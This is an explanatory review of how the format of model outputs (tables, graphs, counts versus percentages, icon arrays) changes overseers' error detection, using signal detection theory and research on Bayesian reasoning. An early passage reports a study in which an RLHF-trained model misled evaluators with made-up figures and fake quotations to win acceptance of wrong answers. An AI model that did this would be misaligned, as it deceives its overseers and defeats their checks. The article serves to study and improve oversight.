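# How the presentation format of model outputs changes overseer accuracy

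## What overseers do and how their accuracy is measured

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges whether a model's output is correct or acceptable. Presentation format is the way content is laid out for the overseer, such as running prose, a table, a graph, a list of separate claims, or text with some passages highlighted. Format can affect which mistakes overseers catch, which good outputs they reject, and how long they take. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people or AI systems judged AI outputs. Much of it comes from older research on diagrams, medical statistics and intelligence analysis, and each of those findings may or may not carry over to AI outputs.

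### Checking an answer against a source

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version of the task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people on Upwork, a freelancing site, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator saw a passage several thousand words long, a question about it, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right answer.

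One question was about open-access journals and the effect of redirecting funds. The model chose the wrong answer, that publishers' funds would increase, and supported it with made-up figures in what looked like quotations from economic studies. An evaluator accepted the answer: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

That model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The model had barely become more accurate, and the evaluators used their full three minutes in both cases. Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive", but most signal detection work on oversight counts rejection as the positive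 response, so this report calls it a "miss" from here on. RLHF changed what the model wrote rather than how it was laid out, so this isn't a finding about format, but it does show how inaccurate evaluators can be.

Models are trained on overseers' judgments, so a model can learn its overseers' systematic errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the causes of these errors, and assumes that the model has more expertise in the task than its raters. Rater error also affects evaluation, because developers compare and advertise models using ratings from anonymous users who, Wen and colleagues point out, may spend about a minute on each rating.

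The law may require checking that people can oversee deployed systems effectively. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must have "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can do this. It is much less clear how to test whether they can. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button, with an experiment that counts how many bad outputs overseers detect. The checklist takes little effort, but oversight that doesn't work could pass it.

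Detecting errors is only part of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce risk, in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, self-control, fitting intentions, and "epistemic access", or enough knowledge of the situation to act well in it. Presentation format mainly affects epistemic access, so improving it doesn't help if everyone ignores the overseer's rejections.

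### The same information, more or less work

Two displays can hold the same information but require very different amounts of work from the reader. Larkin and Simon (1987) made this precise in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the idea to debates over mental images in 1970s cognitive psychology, and to an analogy with computers, where a programmer can encode the same data in several ways, each suited to different processing.

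A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points can contain the same information, but a peak or a sudden break is obvious in the graph and takes some searching to find in the table.

Larkin and Simon divide the reader's work into search (finding the pieces that belong together), recognition (seeing that they match something the reader knows how to use) and inference (drawing the conclusion). Layout matters most for search and recognition. A diagram can group facts that the reader needs at the same time, which may be paragraphs apart in a text. Larkin and Simon argue that inference is largely independent of layout if the reader has equivalent rules.

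An evaluator with three minutes and a long passage will spend much of that time searching it. A layout that shortens the search leaves more time to judge whether the answer is right, which can help the evaluator catch more errors under a deadline. This application to oversight is fairly direct, but it is an extrapolation, because Larkin and Simon reasoned from computer models of pulley and geometry problems and did not study people checking others' work.

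"Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words" includes the word "sometimes" because a diagram helps only if its designer has grouped the right things together and its reader knows how to use it. A strong chess player sees an open file, a clear line of squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees some empty squares. The same reasoning suggests caution about AI judges, the language models that developers use to grade other models' outputs. A layout that suits human readers may have no effect on AI judges, or may affect them differently.

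A change is purely one of format if both displays contain the same information. Moving sales figures from a paragraph into a table qualifies if every figure is kept. Adding the source passage, a confidence score or a second model's verdict doesn't qualify, because any gain in accuracy may come from the added information.

Many studies change both content and display at once, and this isn't always obvious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations against excerpts from customer reviews. The wording of the reviews stayed the same, but in one of the two conditions each excerpt carried a tag with the restaurant's name. The tag is content by Larkin and Simon's test, because in the paper's sample item an auditor without the tags could not tie any excerpt to any restaurant, though Chen and colleagues treat it as part of how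 the evidence is displayed.

### Detection, false alarms, discrimination and threshold

An overseer who must accept or reject each output can accept a wrong one, which is a miss, or reject a correct one, which is a false alarm. The *error detection rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer marks as wrong. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer marks as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who rejects every output detects every error.

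*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying signal detection theory to how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. Psychologists developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century for tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise. For unfair outputs, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness.

In the underlying model, every output arouses some suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for correct ones, in standard deviations. The *response threshold* is the level of suspicion above which the overseer rejects an output. It is usually measured by the criterion c, the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages.

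*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which need only the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. A positive c means the overseer needs a lot of suspicion to reject an output, and a negative c means the overseer needs little. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for correct and wrong outputs. If it doesn't, d′ can change slightly even when only the threshold has moved.

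Now suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and the same overseer could check them in either of two formats.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 90) | 2 | 12 |
| Error detection rate | 50% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 86% |
| d′ | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| c | 1.00 | 0.13 |

For A, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.022) is −2.01, so d′ is 2.01. For B, the z values are 0.84 and −1.11, so d′ is 1.95.

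The overseer is seven points more accurate with A than with B. Accuracy is a poor basis for comparison here, because an overseer who accepted all hundred outputs unread would score 90% and beat B. Discrimination is practically the same in the two formats (with only ten wrong outputs, a gap of 0.06 is too small to be meaningful), but the overseer's threshold for rejecting an output is much lower with B. As a result, the overseer catches three more errors with B but raises ten more false alarms. If a missed error does more than about three and a third times as much harm as a false alarm, B is the better format despite its lower accuracy.

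Accuracy also depends on how common errors are. If half of the outputs are wrong and each format keeps the same two rates, A's accuracy drops to 74% and B's is 83%. The more accurate format in an experiment where half of the outputs are wrong could therefore be the less accurate one at a company where one in ten is wrong, even if the overseer behaves identically in both places.

There is a best threshold for any given situation. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, it follows from the base rate (here, the share of outputs that are wrong), from d′, and from the costs and benefits of each outcome. If only the two mistakes carry costs, the best criterion under the bell-curve assumptions is

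c = (1 / d′) × ln [(share correct × cost of a false alarm) / (share wrong × cost of a miss)]

If a tenth of outputs are wrong and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, this is about 1.1, close to the overseer's value with Format A. If a miss is seven times as harmful as a false alarm, it falls to about 0.13, the overseer's value with Format B.

Chen and colleagues found a threshold shift of this kind in their AI auditors. They varied how much detail the auditors saw about how the recommending model had supposedly checked each recommendation. With untagged reviews, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account of the checking to 0.70 with a detailed one. The auditors could still tell good recommendations from bad at least as well (d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66), but their threshold shifted (c fell from −0.94 to −1.59) and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues calculate that,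 on an even mix of correct and flawed work, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

Those d′ values deserve some caution because the auditors caught 99 to 100% of the errors in every condition. z has no finite value at 100%, so analysts have to lower such rates slightly before they can calculate d′, and near 100% the result depends heavily on that adjustment. The rise in false alarms doesn't have this problem. The detailed account also adds text to the display, so the conditions differ in more than format.

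People show the pattern too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI support that recommends an answer with AI support that helps the user weigh hypotheses, and measures users' sensitivity (d′) separately from their decision threshold (c). Performance was the same with both, but the kind of support changed users' thresholds, and domain expertise didn't prevent this.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

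Research on people who take advice from AI uses different terms for much the same mistakes. *Over-reliance* is accepting a model's output when it is wrong and the overseer would have done better without it. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right.

Papers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice, while *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) also considers what the person would have done alone. With Format A, the overseer let five wrong outputs through. If the overseer would have got two of those five right without the model, the first definition counts all five misses as over-reliance and the second counts only those two. A better layout might also help with the other three, which the overseer would have got wrong anyway, but telling the overseer to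 trust the model less probably wouldn't.

In signal detection measures, over-reliance shows up as misses, though not every miss is over-reliance, and under-reliance shows up as false alarms. Lowering the threshold for rejection reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, while better discrimination can reduce both. A researcher who tested Format B only on wrong outputs would report that it cut misses from five to two, but would not see the twelve correct outputs that the overseer rejected.

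In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly on their own. A doctor who overruled the tool at every disagreement would bring the hospital's accuracy down to 80%. To improve on the tool, doctors have to recognise which of its diagnoses are wrong.

To observe reliance directly, experimenters usually ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice, then ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which exactly one side starts out right:

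| First answer | AI advice | Keeps first answer | Switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Some studies report only how often people switch answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this rate measures reliance but not whether the reliance was appropriate, which requires separate measurements on good and bad advice. The two-answer procedure itself has a drawback for studying oversight. Most overseers never write down an answer before looking at the model's, and having to do so might well make them more careful than usual.

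In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. On average, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice (under-reliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer (over-reliance). Over-reliance rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer, and under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one system agreed with a team's own wrong answer.

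## Counts instead of percentages

When an automated monitor flags an output, the overseer has to judge how likely it is that something is wrong. That probability depends on the base rate as well as the monitor's accuracy, but people often ignore the base rate when they see the figures as percentages. Psychologists have studied this mistake for decades, mostly with problems about medical tests, and have found that more people reach the right answer when they see counts from a single population, though most still get it wrong.

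### The mammography problem

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a problem that goes back to a 1982 paper by Eddy. Among women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman who has breast cancer (the test's *sensitivity*) and 9.6% for a woman who doesn't. The task is to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have breast cancer.

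The answer comes from *Bayes' theorem*, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. Here H is "she has cancer", D is "her mammogram is positive", and P(H|D) is the probability of H given D.

P(H|D) = [P(H) × P(D|H)] / [P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not H) × P(D|not H)]

The numerator is the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive, and the denominator is the share of all women who test positive, whether or not they have cancer.

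P(H|D) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078

So the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer is 7.8%. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. That range is close to the sensitivity, which is the share of women with cancer who test positive.

Here is the same problem in counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without breast cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have breast cancer.

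| Step | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 100% − 1% = 99% | not needed |
| Have cancer and test positive | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 8 (already stated) |
| No cancer but test positive | 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% | 95 (already stated) |
| All positive tests | 0.8% + 9.5% = 10.3% | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Share of positives with cancer | 0.8% ÷ 10.3% = 7.8% | 8 ÷ 103 = 7.8% |

Counts spare the reader the subtraction and both multiplications, and the remaining steps use whole numbers. The reader can also ignore the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it. If cancer were ten times as common, the counts would be 80 and about 86, and the same addition and division would give the new answer.

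Counts of this kind are called *natural frequencies*. They all come from one population, so they keep the base rate visible. The two versions of the problem contain the same information but differ in how easily readers can draw inferences from it. In Larkin and Simon's terms, they are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

### How much counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems like this one to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked through every problem in two versions, a week apart, and wrote down their reasoning. A solution counted as correct only if both the answer and the working were right. Students solved 16% of the problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 46% when they were given as counts.

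Some shorter versions gave only the two figures needed for the final division, either as counts (103 of every 1,000 women test positive, and 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive) or as probabilities (10.3% and 0.8%). Students solved 28% of these problems with probabilities and 50% with counts. Both formats required only one division, so saving steps can't fully explain the advantage of counts. But the question also differed between formats. Students who saw counts filled in "___ out of ___" for a new group of women, while students who saw probabilities estimated a percentage for one woman.

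Describing a group instead of a single person doesn't help if the numbers are still percentages. In a second study, with 15 students in Konstanz, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared probabilities for a single person with percentages of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer". The students solved 66 of 540 problems in the first format and 60 of 540 in the second.

Professionals benefit from counts too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians given counts got 46% of their answers to four diagnostic problems right. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers and business students got 19.7% of answers right with percentages and 38.8% with counts.

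Performance is lower across the wider literature. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found about 4% correct answers with probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, then, about three quarters of people answered incorrectly. The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they had plenty of time (their first session lasted 73 minutes on average) and wrote out their working.

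The size of the advantage varies a lot between studies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an interim version of the meta-analysis, covered 90 effects from 30 papers. The advantage was smaller with short versions of the problems and when both formats came with pictures. Short versions and pictures may help in some of the same ways as counts, which would leave less for the counts to add.

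Wording matters at least as much as either of these. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population on medical screening problems. The standard problems contained phrases like "12 of every 15 such women", which leave the reader to work out which women. The improved version named the group each time, dropped the conditional sentences, and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add the two numbers. Participants did better with counts than with probabilities only when the problems used the improved wording. An interface designer who switches to counts but keeps clumsy wording might therefore gain nothing.

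Counts may also make people's answers less dependent on the story around the numbers. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, reanalysed 1,773 answers to 19 problems, which differed in their stakes and in whether they were about something going wrong. Features like these typically influenced answers more when people saw probabilities or percentages than when they saw counts.

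Counts don't help with every question. The research above is about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of cancer given a positive test. Stegmüller and colleagues (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, studied *joint* probabilities, such as the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. Fenwick and colleagues report that people did better with probabilities than with counts in three of the five displays tested, including plain text. In those three, the probability versions showed the joint probability directly, while readers of the counts had to find and combine two numbers.

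### Why three quarters of people still fail

One reason people fail problems stated in counts is that they turn the counts back into probabilities. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber and colleagues (2018) gave two problems to 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student saw one problem in probabilities and the other in counts, and wrote down all their calculations. The problem stated in counts asked for a "proportion", which a student could give as either "5%" or "10 out of 200".

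Students' accuracy depended far more on the format they calculated with than on the format they were shown. In 49% of the problems with counts, the student converted them to probabilities, and only 9% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 61% when the student kept the counts. In 18% of the problems with probabilities, the student converted them to counts, and 53% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 13% when the student kept the probabilities.

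The students chose their own method, so those who kept the counts might have been better at mathematics. There is some evidence against this. The 42 students training to teach at academic secondary schools, who have more mathematical education, got 50% of the problems right while the others got 21%, yet the two groups calculated with counts about as often (32% and 35% of the time). Weber and colleagues suspect that students drop the counts out of habit, because German schools teach these problems with probabilities, and that students may feel counts aren't proper mathematics.

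Converting the counts can't be the only reason people fail, because 39% of the attempts that kept the counts also failed. Other people divide by the wrong group. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, used a problem in which 55 drunk drivers had accidents and 500 did not, and asked how many car trips with a drunk driver end in an accident. The right answer is 55 out of 555, but many people answered 55 out of 10,000, dividing by all car trips. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, point out that children can do the arithmetic, and suggest that many people don't see clearly what to add or aren't willing to make the effort.

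Training helps, and what people learn from counts seems to last. Fenwick and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which participants learned either to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem or to build grids and trees of counts. Right after training, about 60% of answers were correct in the first group and 75–90% in the second. Five weeks later, the first group's accuracy had dropped to around 20%, while the second group still did well. But participants who had learned the formula and could earn a bonus stayed at about 70%, partly because some of them practised. An organisation could train its overseers with either method, though those who learn the formula would need practice or incentives to retain it.

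### The dispute over why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation, which researchers call the *ecological rationality* account. People and other animals encountered information as a series of individual cases long before anyone invented percentages, so the mind's methods for updating beliefs should work best on counts. On this account, errors with percentages don't show that people lack these methods, just as wrong answers from binary input wouldn't show that a calculator designed for Arabic numerals can't multiply.

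According to the *nested sets* account, counts help because they make it easy to see which groups are part of larger ones. For example, the 8 women with cancer and a positive test are clearly among the 103 who tested positive. If this is right, any other layout that makes these relationships equally clear should work just as well.

One way to test this is to use *normalized frequencies*, which are counts without the nesting. In the mammography problem they would read: 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer, 800 out of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 out of 1,000 women without cancer test positive. Each count refers to a separate 1,000 women, so the 800 aren't a subset of the 10. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014) describes a 1999 experiment in which Lewis and Keren compared the two kinds of count. With natural frequencies,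 30% of people answered correctly, compared with only 4% with normalized frequencies.

So counts alone don't help. This weakens Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's theory less than it might seem, because the theory was about counts that someone collects by tallying cases as they come, which are always nested. They have replied to critics along these lines and also argued that nesting was part of their account from the start.

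The reverse test keeps the nesting and removes the counts. In 2001, Girotto and Gonzalez did this by describing the problem in "chances", and they took the results as evidence that nesting is enough. But people can read "6 chances out of 100" as a count. According to Chapman and Liu, Brase found in 2008 that people who read chances as counts were more likely to get the answer right. A later training study again supports the nested-sets explanation, because students improved about equally whether their training used chances or frequencies.

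Evidence about numeracy, or skill with basic numbers and probabilities, is harder to interpret. Chapman and Liu split 346 college students into two groups by their score on an 11-item numeracy test and gave each student one problem with probabilities and one with counts.

| Correct answers | High numeracy | Low numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical problem, probabilities | 1% | 0% |
| Medical problem, counts | 27% | 7% |
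| Car problem, probabilities | 7% | 1% |
| Car problem, counts | 31% | 10% |

Both groups did better with counts, but the more numerate students gained much more. Chapman and Liu suggest that this is a problem for the evolutionary account, since evolution shapes a whole species, not just its more numerate members. The result seems like weak evidence either way, because even if everyone has an evolved ability to reason with counts, they still have to extract the right counts from a paragraph of text, and numerate people are probably better at that. Brase has defended the evolutionary account with a similar argument.

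Ayal and Beyth-Marom's explanation uses two simpler factors, the number of mental steps remaining and whether the question is in the same form as the data. In their four laboratory studies, people did better on questions that asked for counts only when the data were also counts and one step was enough. When the question was about a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if it asked for a probability, because a probability applies to a group of any size. The interim meta-analysis doesn't fully fit this explanation, since it found a smaller advantage for counts when the answer format matched the data. But few studies had varied the match directly, so the controlled experiments are probably the better guide.

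The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, notes that most researchers on both sides accept a combination of clearer nesting, a better match between data and question, and easier arithmetic. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, favor ecological rationality but also see little disagreement about how to build a problem that people can solve. A designer can follow that shared advice without settling the question about evolution.

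### Reading an alarm

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent completes 1,000 runs, and 10 of them contain a serious error. A monitor checks every run and flags the ones that look suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

In percentages, the monitor has a 90% error detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Only 9 of its 59 flags are right, or about 15%, but an overseer who sees only those two rates could easily make the physicians' mistake and conclude that about 90% are right. The monitor is still useful, because a flagged run is about fifteen times as likely as the average run to contain a serious error, and only 1 of the 941 unflagged runs contains one.

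The closest problem to this in the experiments is about tax returns, one of four problems that the managers and business students solved. In it, 20% of returns are incorrect. A check detects an error in 30% of the incorrect returns and also reports an error in 10% of the correct ones, so about 43% of reported errors are real.

A display could read: "The monitor flagged 59 of the last 1,000 runs. Of those 59, 9 contained a serious error." This leaves the overseer almost nothing to work out. A designer who knows these figures could also print "15%", because the difficulty in the experiments comes from making people calculate the answer. Unlike the percentage, though, the counts show how much evidence there is. With 9 correct flags out of 59, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 27% (a 95% confidence interval). With 900 out of 5,900, the range would be about 14% to 16%.

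Two mistakes are easy to make when replacing percentages with counts. The first is to write that the monitor flags "90 of every 100 faulty runs and 5 of every 100 sound runs". These look like natural frequencies but are normalized, and Lewis and Keren's result suggests that they would help no more than percentages. The second is to take the counts from a test set with an unrealistic base rate. If a developer tested the same monitor on 500 faulty runs and 500 sound ones, it would flag about 450 of the faulty runs and 25 of the sound ones, so a flag would appear to be right 95% of the time.

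Designers can't rely on overseers to tell them which format works better. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, people did consistently better with counts than with percentages, but rated the two formats as almost equally useful.

Overseers might also learn how far to trust a monitor without seeing any statistics. Sirota and colleagues note that people who see representative cases one after another, with feedback on each, often come close to the probabilities given by Bayes' theorem. Learning this way would require someone to tell the overseer, after each flag, whether there really was an error.

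All of these experiments test whether people can work out a probability, so they give no reason to think that counts improve an overseer's discrimination between faulty and sound runs once a flagged run is open. Counts could plausibly change the response threshold, however. Suppose the overseer reads the 59 flagged runs with a d′ of 2, and that misses and false alarms are equally harmful. If the overseer knows that 15% of flags are right, the best criterion c is about 0.86, at which the overseer catches about 5 of the 9 errors and rejects about 2 of the 50 sound runs. An overseer who thinks that 90% of flags are right would set c at about −1.1, catching practically all of the errors but rejecting about 27 of the sound runs.

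## Tables, diagrams and icon arrays

The better display depends on the overseer's question as well as the data. A table works well for looking up a single number, such as last week's error rate on medical questions, because it gives the exact value. Checking whether errors have risen since an update means comparing many numbers, and a line graph makes a rise easy to see.

### Cognitive fit

By the late 1980s, experiments comparing tables with graphs had produced contradictory results. In 1991, the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed an explanation that she called *cognitive fit*. Symbolic tasks require finding a particular value, while spatial tasks require working out how values relate, such as which of two is growing faster. Tables present symbols, and graphs present spatial relationships. When the display and the task are of different kinds, the reader has to convert the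 information from one form to the other, for example by estimating a number from the height of a line, which takes time and introduces errors.

On this account, neither format is better overall, and the winner of any experiment depends on what the experimenter asked.

### Four ways to show 100 people

Most research on pictures of probabilities uses problems like the mammography problem. Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021), in *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, used a version with small numbers. Out of 100 people, 6 have a disease, and 4 of those 6 test positive. Of the 94 healthy people, 16 test positive. So 4 of the 20 people who test positive have the disease.

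A *2×2 table* crosses the two facts about each person:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Healthy | 16 | 78 | 94 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A *tree* starts with the 100 people, branches into 6 ill and 94 healthy, and then splits each group by test result. It ends in the same four numbers as the table but doesn't show the total of 20, because the 4 and the 16 are on different branches.

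An *icon array* has one symbol per person. Here squares are ill people, circles are healthy people, and filled symbols are positive tests:

```
■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●
● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

An *Euler diagram* shows each group as a closed shape. A circle for the 6 ill people overlaps an ellipse for the 20 people who test positive, and the overlap stands for the 4 people in both groups. If the designer draws the areas to scale, the overlap fills a fifth of the ellipse, and the reader can estimate by eye what share of the people who test positive are ill.

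In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier (2015) gave 259 school students two problems with a tree, a 2×2 table or no picture. The trees and tables helped when they were filled with counts but were of little help when filled with percentages.

Böcherer-Linder and Eichler compared five pictures, according to an editorial by Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues (2019) in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Showing clearly which groups sit inside which mattered most, followed by showing separate, countable objects. This fits the nested-sets explanation of why counts help, though it leaves some role for counting.

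### Trees against tables

*An Eye-Tracking Study of Statistical Reasoning With Tree Diagrams* (Bruckmaier, Binder and colleagues, 2019) recorded where 24 students looked while they answered questions using a tree diagram or a 2×2 table. The students saw no text apart from the question and had 30 seconds for each answer. The tables left out one set of totals because it would have given away part of the answer to the hardest questions. Here are the shares of correct answers, with the medical version of each kind of question.

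| Kind of question | Tree, percentages | Table, percentages | Tree, counts | Table, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of all women have cancer and test positive? | 46% | 96% | 50% | 79% |
| What share of women with cancer test positive? | 83% | 25% | 88% | 75% |
| What share of women who test positive have cancer? | 6% | 31% | 40% | 79% |

Cognitive fit would predict this pattern. One cell of a percentage table gives the answer to the first question, and one branch of a percentage tree gives the answer to the second. Readers did well with each display on the question it answered directly and much worse on the other. Neither display contains the answer to the third question, but readers can get it from the table by adding two cells and dividing, while the percentage tree also requires them to multiply.

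Every student saw the trees first, with the medical problem, and then the tables, with a problem about students choosing an economics course, so practice or an easier topic could explain some of the tables' advantage. But practice can't explain why students did better with trees on the second question. The finding that the better format depends on the question is therefore more secure than the tables' lead on the third question.

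The students' mistakes also differed between displays. On questions of the third kind, the most common mistake with tables was to report the share of everyone who was in both groups, which is printed in a cell. With trees, it was to reverse the question and report, for example, the share of women with cancer who test positive. Students made this mistake 27 times with trees and 3 times with tables. When asked how likely a woman with a negative mammogram is to be free of cancer, eight students answered 90.4%, which is the share of healthy women who test negative and is printed on a branch. The correct answer is 99.8%. The eye tracker showed that these students had mostly ignored the branches about women with cancer. Designers should therefore expect some readers to mistake a prominent number for the answer to their question.

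### Adding a picture to the text

Interfaces often show a diagram beside the text instead of replacing it, and the evidence that this helps is much weaker. *Assessing the Effect of Visualizations on Bayesian Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (Micallef, Dragicevic and Fekete, 2012) lists some conflicting results from earlier laboratory studies. In one, 48% of people answered correctly with an Euler diagram and 20% without, but each condition had only 25 people, and rewriting the text to make the groups it described clearer helped about as much. In a larger study by Gary Brase, 35% answered correctly with text alone, 35% with an Euler diagram and 48% with an icon array. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that 76% answered correctly both with and without an icon array.

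Micallef and colleagues then ran their own test with 168 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker solved three problems stated in counts, shown as text alone or as text with one of six pictures: two Euler diagrams, an icon array and three hybrids that placed icons inside Euler diagrams. Workers got 6% of answers exactly right with text alone and 7% to 21% with a picture, depending on which one. The typical size of their errors didn't differ reliably between the seven conditions.

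This is weak evidence that pictures have no effect. Accuracy averaged 13% across the six pictures, about twice the figure for text, and 24 people per condition is too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit. But even if the doubling is real, nearly nine in ten answers with a picture were wrong.

The type of diagram affected speed. People took a median of 168 seconds with an Euler diagram that showed the whole population as a single circle, and 72 seconds with one that showed ill and healthy people as two separate shapes. There was no reliable difference in accuracy. The time saved might matter to an overseer with a long queue. Most people were at least reasonably confident, but their confidence had almost no correlation with the size of their errors.

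Ottley and colleagues got a similar result in 2016. They found no reliable difference in accuracy between text with a picture and text alone, according to *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues, 2023).

### Why the picture may not help

One possible reason is that matching the text to the picture takes effort. A reader who sees "16 will receive a positive test result" has to find the 16 symbols, remember them, and go back for the next sentence. A second experiment by Micallef and colleagues gives this explanation some support. Adding a picture to the mammography problem again helped little, even when the text referred to the picture, but pictures were more effective when the text contained no numbers.

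Micallef and colleagues explain this result differently. Without numbers, people can't calculate, so they estimate from the picture, and a rough estimate may be closer to the truth than an exact calculation that goes wrong. If they are right, the benefit comes from discouraging bad arithmetic. That would help little on a dashboard, where overseers need the numbers for other purposes and software can do the arithmetic.

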